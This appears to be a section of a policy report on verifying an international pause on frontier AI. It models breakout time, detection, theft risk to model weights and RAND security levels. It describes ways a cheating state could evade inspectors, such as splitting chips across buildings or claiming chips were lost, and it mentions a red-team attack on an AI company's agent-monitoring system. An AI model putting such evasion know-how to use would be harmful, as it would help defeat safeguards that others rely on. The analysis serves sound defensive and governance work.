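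The same group's argument that breakthroughs are rare may not hold if a model is stolen. The reply says that a breakthrough would be a greater concern if there were reason to expect much more effort to find one. Two thousand copies of a model near TED-AI, searching day and night for methods that work on few chips, would be such a reason. The project would have a strong incentive to use them for this because it has no other way to make up for its lack of hardware, and it has enough chips to experiment on the kind of toy models that Byrnes has in mind.

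In Gan's equation, a more efficient algorithm can be treated as extra chips. With ε at 1/2, an algorithm that made the covert project's research computation ten times as efficient would cut the second half from 76 months to 24. A hundredfold improvement would cut it to 7.6 months, as if the project had the leading programme's million chips (calculated for this report). One participant in the discussion believes that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a project that found no such algorithm and needed 76 months would have to replace its chips in secret before it could finish.

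## Comparing breakout time with the time to detect and respond

A covert project that needs 76 months to break out can be stopped if the other parties find it in the first year and act. If nobody notices it for seven years, it succeeds. Drafters therefore have to compare breakout time with how long the other parties would take to detect a breach and respond to it. An agreement passes the test if

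detection time + response time < breakout time

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets a similar standard. Detection should be very likely, and it should come before the cheat gains any meaningful advantage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that detecting a forbidden training run after the cheat has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The covert project in the running example could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three days, so inspectors would have to notice the run almost immediately to interrupt it.

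When a project starts from a stolen model, the other parties might detect the theft or find the chips running the copy. Either way, they then have to convince others that a breach occurred.

### Detecting the theft

Discovering the theft would give the earliest warning, possibly before the thief has done any further training, but the holder would have to notice the intrusion or the transfer. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state espionage organisations with more than 1,000 staff that can sustain an operation for years. Their hackers attack a project's networks while other staff recruit its employees and tamper with its hardware.

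Holders may also keep quiet about a theft. TIME reports that researchers learned from conversations with security officials and data-centre operators about one attack on a leading US technology company's AI data centre, in which the attackers stole intellectual property. Other governments could not count on hearing about a theft that way.

The delay could range from hours to the whole length of the pause. A cautious estimate assumes that nobody detects the theft and that any warning has to come from the chips.

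### Finding the hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI requires less computation. Inspectors can monitor declared chips one by one, and they can track new chips because only a few factories make them. But smaller hidden data centres are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

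Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The covert project could drop below that limit by dividing its chips between two buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect cheats to spread their training across sites in this way. They consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than looking for secret data centres.

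Public records reveal the locations of too few AI chips to rule out a covert project. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but located the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Governments could locate more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites, but the covert project's 10,000 chips would be 0.05% of the total.

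*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that is underwater or otherwise well hidden, although records from suppliers of its specialised equipment might reveal it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with undeclared sites and depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies. For AI, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, still lists monitoring of foreign computing as something intelligence agencies should develop.

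In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also think most verification methods need years of development, though they expect inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track every new chip, they need to search for existing ones only when the agreement begins. That first search is especially important because a project that is not found then might stay hidden for a long time. There is no good basis for estimating how many months it would take to find.

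### Proving the breach

In the days and weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more intelligence. The paper considers equivalent physical evidence unlikely for AI.

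A government that cheats may also offer an innocent explanation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a government that says some of its chips have gone missing when it has moved them to a secret data centre. They suggest building chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. The other parties could then refuse to renew the licences of the missing chips, and a government that had really lost them would have no reason to object.

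Deciding how much proof is enough is a political choice. Daley gives the example of the 1963 test-ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

Daley expects the same dispute over AI, made harder because inspectors who check a data centre may learn how a rival's companies and armed forces use it. Daley expects governments to restrict access for this reason, and critics to demand more access because of the doubt that remains. To save time in a crisis, Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and to set up a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity.

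### Notice periods and response time

Response time depends on what the other parties intend to do. They may resume their own AI development, impose sanctions or attack the hidden data centre. If the agreement requires notice before a member resumes development, the notice period counts toward response time.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider. The paper considers an outsider that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site takes twelve. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international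 agreements.

The MIRI draft's twelve-month notice period gives members more warning when one of them leaves openly, but it binds them for longer when an outsider is catching up. Theft also weakens the basis for Finke's four-month figure. An outsider that already has the chips to run a stolen model at the agreement's ceiling catches up with members on the day of the theft, while members that follow the notice rule stay bound for another four months.

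### Gan's agreement game

Gan uses game theory to work out how much monitoring would deter a breakout and whether both countries would pay for it.

In the main example, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to pause for 36 months. The leader's best model is an Automated Coder, and the follower is six months behind. Each country can comply or secretly keep advancing. The table lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second, excluding the cost of monitoring.

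| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan builds these payoffs from a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling advanced AI. The countries split the value of control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Complying therefore yields 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout yields 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control.

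Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring changes this because a country caught cheating early enough would face a race. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. If they discover it within the response window, w, the other country can still recover its position by restarting development, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the other country would also get 1.0 by racing, but only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

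The chance that the cheat escapes discovery throughout the window is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. If restarting takes no time, w starts at 12, because the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Deterrence then requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

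Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring to deter a breakout.

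Monitoring that deters a breakout may still fail to stop one. At the minimum monitoring rate, a country that cheats succeeds about 68% of the time. Deterrence works only because the other 32% of attempts end in a damaging race. At the highest rate the countries would accept, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would accept (calculated for this report). A government that cannot tolerate even one successful breakout would need a stricter standard than Gan's.

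### Why the response window shrinks

If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant pace, Gan's formula is

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

where G is the capability gap, δ is the share of the gap that the leader's knowledge closes each month, and a is the pace of the follower's own research. What the follower can learn from the leader diminishes as the gap closes. This is why a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

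During a pause that both countries respect, G stays the same, but Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. After two years, each country has 16 times as much. Because research speeds up only with the square root of computation, the follower could do its own research four times as fast. A comparison of the two countries' models would still show a six-month gap.

The table shows how this affects the agreement in Gan's full calculation, which lets the follower's research speed up. The last column gives the value of cooperation after paying for monitoring, and it has to exceed the 1.0 that each country would get from racing.

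| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but the burden on the countries would outweigh what they gain from cooperating. A fixed deadline for detection also stops working. Finding a secret programme ten months after it starts is soon enough if it started on the first day of the pause, but if it started a year later, the follower would have overtaken the leader by then.

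The date when cooperation ends is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries commit to doing the same safety research, cooperation extends to month 25.5 because it is then safer and worth more.

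Gan also tests the higher risk in the underlying scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes credible at month 6.1, after some safety research, and cooperation is sustainable only from then until month 10.4.

Gan's 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long an agreement like Plan A would last. If Plan A's controls on new chips keep a covert project's computing capacity from growing, the window would no longer shrink for this reason, though better algorithms could still shrink it.

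The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes the frozen model. But in the same scenario, a leader that never notices the breakout and restarts on schedule after 36 months still reaches TED-AI first. The game therefore fits a world where even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it against its rival before either reaches TED-AI.

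### What theft does to the window

Gan's main example leaves out theft. A follower that steals the leader's weights closes the capability gap at once, so G and the catch-up time are both zero. The monitoring rate needed for deterrence, ξ / w, then becomes infinite, so no amount of monitoring will deter a thief if overtaking the frozen model is enough to win. The follower's public models may still be six months behind, so the leader may think it has a year to respond when it has no time.

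The agreement then rests on how long the thief needs to go far enough beyond the frozen frontier for its lead to be decisive. Gan studies a similar case, in which two rivals have equal capability and equal computing capacity from the start. The size of a decisive lead is Δ, measured in months of progress at the leader's full speed from the Automated Coder onward. For rivals with unequal computing capacity, the same equations give

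w = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / (κ × 2^(d/12))]

where d is the number of months since the pause began and κ is the pace of the thief's research relative to the leader's, with both using the same model. Gan's case is κ = 1. Applying the formula to a thief with fewer chips is this report's inference, not a result from the paper.

If the thief has as much computing capacity as the leader, the results are the same as Gan's for equal rivals. With a decisive lead of 12 months, the window starts at 12 months and shrinks to 3.9 months after two years. Cooperation is supportable until month 12.4. With a decisive lead of six months, the window is already shorter than the critical 6.89 months on the first day, so an agreement could never start.

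The follower in Gan's main example has much less computing capacity than the leader, and its own research moves at about 13% of the leader's pace. The table, calculated for this report, shows how many months the follower would need to gain a decisive lead with and without theft.

| Decisive lead | From the start, no theft | From the start, stolen weights | From month 24, no theft | From month 24, stolen weights |
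|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead at all | 12.0 | 0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 3 months | 21.4 | 15.5 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 28.4 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| 12 months | 39.2 | 37.3 | 20.7 | 18.5 |

Theft matters most if a small lead is decisive. In the last row, it shortens the breakout by only about two months, because most of the follower's work comes after it has caught up. Theft at the start saves less than the 12 months of catching up, because a follower that catches up without stealing has more computing capacity by then and advances faster afterward.

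The 3-month row shows how a theft could undo an agreement. Two years into the pause, the follower needs 9.7 months to break out without theft, well over the critical window, but only 5.3 months with it. At the highest monitoring rate the countries would pay for, the chance of catching the follower in time falls from 42% to 26%, below the minimum of 32% that deterrence requires (calculated for this report).

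If the frontier is frozen at the Automated Coder, the same equations imply that the covert project, which has a fixed stock of chips, would need about 33 months to gain a 3-month lead and 72 months to gain a 6-month lead, whenever it begins (calculated for this report). It would need less time if the frozen model were more capable. These estimates leave more time for detection than those for Gan's follower, but they depend on the same square-root assumption.

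### How much of a lead a cheat could build

Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which the parties always detect cheating eventually but the cheat may have built a lead by then. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and count losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Complying is then the better choice if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1

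If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56% (calculated for this report). Aarne and Petrie admit that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which could make cheating more tempting than it is in their model.

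They argue that verification helps by keeping a cheating country's lead small. If two countries are evenly matched, quick detection keeps the first cheater's chance of winning close to 50%. They compare two kinds of agreement. In one, governments verify each other's chips but can use their own freely, so the victim of a breach can respond at once. In the other, the chips themselves block forbidden training, so a country that secretly finds a way around the block could build a larger lead while its rival works out how to remove the restrictions from its own chips.

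Both countries can respond at once because they keep large amounts of unrestricted computing capacity, but that capacity could also allow a very fast race if the agreement collapses.

In this model, theft raises the chance that a trailing country would win by cheating. Suppose the chance is 30% without the leader's weights and 80% with them. With the limit at 74%, theft would change the country's better option from complying to cheating, and the other parties might see no sign of the change. A thief with few chips would gain less, because a leader that discovered the breach in time could restart with far more computing capacity.

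## How long weights must stay secure under a frozen frontier

A leader that discovers a breach in time can restart its own development, but it can't take back stolen weights. Holders therefore have to prevent theft for as long as the weights are worth stealing. That may be less than a year in a race, but it can be the whole length of an agreement that freezes the frontier.

### Why a freeze preserves a stolen model's rank

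In a race, developers soon overtake a stolen model. METR tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a stolen copy of the best model would have half the leading model's time horizon after 3.6 months and about a tenth after a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

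The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. With a 10% margin, a year-old model would be behind by a factor of 8 to 13 (calculated for this report). An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, also found growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

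In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) doubts that such benchmarks describe real research. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. If Naam is right, a stolen model still falls behind, but more slowly than tenfold a year.

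In a race, a thief therefore has to keep stealing. Banerjee notes that attackers might get only one chance, because companies would tighten security after a theft, but wouldn't be surprised if they got many. Meanwhile, open models, which trail the leaders by a few months, catch up with the copy the thief already has.

While a ceiling holds, nobody may train a model better than the ceiling model, so a copy of that model stolen in the first year still matches the best permitted model in the last. One successful theft gives the thief the best permitted AI for the rest of the term, so the holders have to defeat every attempt until the ceiling rises.

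Holders also can't make stolen weights useless by replacing them, as they can with an encryption key they suspect someone has copied. A stolen copy of the ceiling model works as well as before even after the holder trains a substitute.

Weights can be stolen before an agreement begins. *AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal modelled on the Iran deal, describes one kind of pause that would freeze development at the existing frontier. A spy agency might already have stolen a copy of that frontier model during the race, expecting to get perhaps a year's use out of it. The freeze would keep the copy valuable for as long as the pause lasted.

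Finke points out that a limit on training computation alone wouldn't freeze the frontier permanently. Once better methods let lawful models match the ceiling model, the stolen copy would start to fall behind, as it would in a race. The more effectively an agreement restricts research, the longer the weights have to stay secure.

### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose that each holder has the same chance, p, of losing the weights in any year, and that a theft from one holder makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely. A holder gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of the holders get through all of the years with that probability multiplied by itself once for every holder and year. So

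chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)^(holders × years)

The formula counts "at least one" because a thief needs only one copy and can pass it on. Banerjee thinks other states might pay $100 million or more for a stolen frontier model.

In the running example, five holders keep the weights for five years, which makes 25 holder-years. If each holder has a 5% yearly risk of losing its weights, the chance that at least one loses them during the pause is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. The table gives the chance for other risks and periods, always with five holders (calculated for this report).

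| Yearly risk per holder | Six months | Five years | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 72% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.42% | 1% | 10% | 19% | 34% |

In a race, a model keeps much of its value for roughly six months. By then, at METR's rate, its time horizon is about a third of the leader's. If security leaves a 12% chance of theft over six months, the chance over the five-year pause is 72%. To keep the five-year chance below 10%, each holder's yearly risk has to stay below about 0.42%, or about one theft per holder every 240 years.

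The 5% is an assumption, and a record of no known thefts would do little to test it. If each of five holders had a 5% yearly risk, there would still be an 8% chance that none of them lost its weights in ten years (calculated for this report). A holder may also never notice that someone has copied its files. If an agreement needs a risk of 0.42%, that has to be established by examining the defences.

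### A two-year standard over five years

In 2024, a commenter on the forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, what do we do?* proposed a standard for companies whose AI makes AI research ten times as fast: a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights should fail 80 to 90% of the time over two years. The commenter used "top-priority" to mean the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND describes these as comparable to 1,000 leading experts spending years on one target with up to $1 billion. Such a team could also use the state's legal cover and its access to communications networks.

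In a race, at METR's rate, a two-year-old model has about a hundredth of the leader's time horizon. In the running example, however, the defences have to last five years rather than two, and at five organisations. The table, calculated for this report, extends the standard, assuming that every holder faces an attack of this kind throughout.

| Chance that the attack fails over two years | Theft within five years, one holder | Theft within five years, five holders |
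|---|---|---|
| 80% | 43% | 94% |
| 90% | 23% | 73% |

For five holders to keep the total below 10%, the attack on each would have to fail 99.2% of the time over two years. The 5% yearly risk in the running example nearly matches the stricter end of the proposed standard, so the example already assumes good security.

Another commenter, who had worked in formal security, thought even 80% was out of reach. After hearing which attackers the standard covered, this commenter still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in active use for two years. The first commenter worried that the standard might soon be too weak, because states might attack with unprecedented effort as AI became more important. A freeze would give states another reason to increase their effort, since a stolen model would stay useful for longer and could justify a larger budget.

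### Shared weaknesses, divided attackers and fewer holders

Real holders would share weaknesses. If all five use the same chips, software and contractors, one flaw could expose them all. For a given yearly risk per holder, shared flaws make it less likely that any theft happens, because thefts come in clusters instead of being spread across the years. If half of each holder's 5% risk came from flaws common to all five, the five-year chance of a theft would be about 53%. If all of it did, the chance would be 23%, the same as for a single holder (calculated for this report). However, attackers would work harder to find a flaw that exposes five organisations than one that exposes a single organisation, so the yearly risk might rise above 5%.

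Attackers also have limited resources. The range of 73 to 94% assumes that all five holders face a top-priority operation for five years. If only one state is trying, and its only team of that quality targets one holder at a time, the range falls to 23 to 43%, the same as for a single holder. But several states might try, and each would look for the weakest holder. Suppose four holders each have a yearly risk of 1% and the fifth has a risk of 10%. The five-year chance of a theft is then 52%, and removing the weights from the fifth holder cuts it to 18% (calculated for this report).

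Reducing the number of holders lowers the risk of theft even if they are all equally secure. If each holder has a 5% yearly risk of theft, the chance of a theft over five years is 40% with two holders and 23% with one. A single holder could also meet the 10% target with a yearly risk of about 2.1%, five times the limit for each of five holders.

But every attacker would then focus on the same organisation. AI Frontiers expects that even a single national AI project would face attacks by many routes, including a physical raid on the building as a last resort.

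A government could also concentrate its help on one project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government assistance. Putting the weights in one place would do less to protect training methods, which are harder to contain. An agreement between the United States and China would probably need at least two holders, because neither government is likely to let the other have the only copy of the best model.

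### When in the term the theft happens

A thief who steals the model in the last month of a pause has little time to use it before the ceiling rises. If the aim is to stop anyone completing a breakout during the term, the thefts that matter are those that leave enough time to finish:

dangerous period = length of the agreement − breakout time after the theft

The earlier calculations with Gan's equation assumed a stolen model halfway between Automated Coder and TED-AI. Starting from that model, the running example's covert project would need 54 months to break out if it used all its chips for research, and the larger hidden project in Plan A would need about 42. The table, calculated for this report, shows the chance that a theft happens early enough for the thief to finish, assuming five holders with a 5% yearly risk and that nobody discovers the project.

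| Breakout time after the theft | Five-year pause | Twenty-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the stolen model is itself dangerous | 72% | 99% |
| 42 months | 32% | 99% |
| 54 months | 12% | 98% |

Whether weights need protection for the whole term depends on how long the term is. In a five-year pause, a slow thief has to steal the model in the first months, so good security at the start prevents most of the danger. In a halt that lasts decades, like the one MIRI proposes, security matters in nearly every year.

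A later theft is still harmful. A thief who had made two years of secret progress by the end of the pause would enter open development with a lead over everyone who had complied. The breakout times in this table are also too uncertain to justify relaxing security after the first year.

### Why a stolen model may improve with age

Stolen weights stay the same, but the model can become more capable as people learn to use it better. Lawful users of the ceiling model will keep finding better ways to instruct it, connect it to other software and divide a job among many copies. If they publish these methods, the methods will work just as well on the stolen copy. An agreement that stops large training runs doesn't necessarily stop this progress.

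The thief can also train the model further without obeying the agreement's limits. With a twentieth of its chips, the covert project could do about 63 post-training runs a year at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP (calculated for this report), and it could also do larger runs. It might use them to specialise the model in AI research. By the end of the pause, its copy could be better at AI research than any model the holders were allowed to have.

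Cheaper computation adds to the effect. *AI breakout time* notes that more efficient chips let an operator spend more tokens on each question, which can improve the answers. They also let the operator run more copies. The covert project can run about 2,000 at first. If better chips and software doubled that number every two years, it could run about 11,000 by the end of a five-year pause (calculated for this report from an assumed rate). The same growth might let a buyer who could barely run the model in the first year run it comfortably by the fifth.

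Some of the model's uses would lose value. Its knowledge of the world would go out of date unless the thief updated it. Holders could use the same model to find and repair flaws in software, leaving fewer for the thief to exploit. Its help with AI research should stay useful for longer, because the thief uses it on its own systems and no repair by others can prevent that.

Banerjee considers help with AI research a good reason to steal a model that a company hasn't released. For example, if an unreleased GPT-8 makes AI research five times as fast, a country that steals it gets the same speed-up. In a race, that country's rivals would soon have a better model. Under a freeze, they aren't allowed to build one, while the thief uses the stolen model to build its own.

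### If laggards may catch up

The argument is weaker if the agreement lets everyone reach the ceiling, because a member country that is behind can then lawfully build what it would otherwise have to steal. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Gan assumes that a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. On these figures, stealing the weights would save that country about a year out of a five-year pause.

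*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if the loser of an AI race can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less harmful, so both sides have less reason to race. Better security would then make racing more attractive. The post calls this one plausible effect and doesn't claim that security does more harm than good.

Both arguments concern the balance between rivals who would have similar models anyway. A state outside the agreement that lacks the chips or skill to reach the ceiling on its own still gains years from a theft. A member that has caught up lawfully can also copy its own company's model to a hidden site. Its breakout time is then the same as a thief's, so inspectors have to watch for secret copying by lawful holders as well as theft.

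Letting laggards catch up also increases the number of organisations with a model at the ceiling. If that number rose from five to ten, a 5% yearly risk of theft at each would give a 92% chance of at least one theft over five years (calculated for this report). The members would also have less time to react to one another, since Gan's response window shrinks faster between equal rivals.

### If the ceiling is low

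A leak of the best permitted model might be tolerable if that model is far enough from anything dangerous. *AI breakout time* calls for a breakout time of two to three years, which is already measured from the best permitted model, so stealing that model wouldn't shorten it.

This is the best answer to the argument, since it doesn't require perfect security. But a breakout time of two or three years is shorter than the pause. If breakout takes three years, a thief who takes the model during the first two years of a five-year pause can still finish before it ends. At a 5% yearly risk, the chance of a theft in those two years is 40% (calculated for this report). A low ceiling gives the other parties time to find the covert project but doesn't guarantee that they will.

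### If defenders use the time

A freeze also gives holders time to improve their security. A company that pauses to rebuild its defences may lose its lead in a race, but it loses much less under a ceiling, where it also has one unchanging model to protect. According to the summary accompanying *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reaching the highest level of protection on RAND's scale could take five years of research and development and massive investment.

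That is as long as the pause in the running example. If the better protection arrives only at the end, the chance of a theft is still 72%. If security instead improves steadily, with each holder's risk starting at 5% a year and halving every year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 39%, and 23 points of that come from the first year. Even if the freeze continued forever, the total would rise only to about 40% (calculated for this report).

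Fast improvement would therefore remove most of the extra risk of a long agreement, but not the risk at the beginning. If each holder's risk halved every year, it would have to start at about 1.1%, well below the 5% in the example, to keep the five-year chance below 10%. Attackers would use the same years to recruit employees and study the holders' systems, and no later improvement would recover a copy taken in the first year. Governments that want to rely on better security would need to start improving it before the ceiling takes effect.

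## Judging whether the holders' security is good enough

Before a ceiling takes effect, governments need to know how well each holder protects its weights. Nobody can directly measure the yearly risk of theft, so security specialists ask which attackers a system could withstand. Developers and researchers now refer to the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that draws on interviews with 31 experts.

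### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A restricted interface to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
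| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. Nevo and colleagues identify about 38 kinds of attack, about a dozen of which probably only states could carry out. They warn that, in most cases, a weakness to just one kind can be enough to lose the weights. Extra spending on guards therefore doesn't make up for poor software, or vice versa.

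SL4 might be enough for a model that is a low-priority target for states. Under a long freeze, the ceiling model would probably be a top-priority target, so its holders would need SL5. Even SL5 may not be enough, because RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations, and gives no probability. If a holder faced one such operation a year and defeated nine out of ten, its yearly risk of theft would be 10%, about 24 times the 0.42% that the running example requires (calculated for this report).

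In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. The experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance, not a standard, so an assessor can't establish a holder's level just by confirming that each measure is in place.

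The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of security engineers and AI company staff, has begun to turn the top level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, concentrates on what companies have to start years ahead, such as buildings and chip design. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That would be just in time for an agreement on Plan A's schedule. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a matching five-level scale for protecting algorithmic insights, with 44 kinds of attack.

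### What developers claim

In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She added that no company states its level publicly.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes which attackers it expects to stop. Its security programme is meant to protect its weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, which is easily confused with RAND's SL3. RAND's level is meant to cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

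The company's next risk report, in August, kept these exclusions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. It expects the problem to get harder, partly because models now run at more sites, some better defended than others. It also thinks that blocking distillation makes theft more attractive by leaving fewer other ways to get the model's abilities. Anthropic lists ten security controls in its report but redacts caveats on six, without identifying which six.

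The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can automate AI research, but Anthropic does not commit to doing so alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's concern that a developer that adopted such security alone might fall behind. An agreement that bound every holder would remove much of this objection.

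In the same policy, Anthropic says that parties under a credible safety regime need not be treated as threats to each other's weights. That exception would be dangerous in an arms agreement, because a member that secretly cheats is one of the most likely thieves, and signing the agreement may be its best cover. Holders would have to defend against the other members' intelligence services for as long as the ceiling lasts.

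Progress toward SL5 has been uneven. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to find out how much slower its work would be in isolation, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the project as completed, although the company says it did not focus on simulating physical security controls, which was part of the original goal. It has since set goals, due in July 2027, for the physical security of its data centres.

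An outside researcher from METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed. The exercise did not establish whether a state could steal the weights, and most public evidence on that question still comes from the AI companies.

### Known incidents

Nevo and colleagues count at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to include a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights by a state, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit, compares leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets with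 publicly reported attacks and finds that most of the targets never appeared in those reports.

Several incidents in 2026 involved unauthorised access or loss of control but not stolen weights. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies got a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors could query the models but not copy them. The distillation campaigns that American agencies described in September also extracted models' answers rather than their weights.

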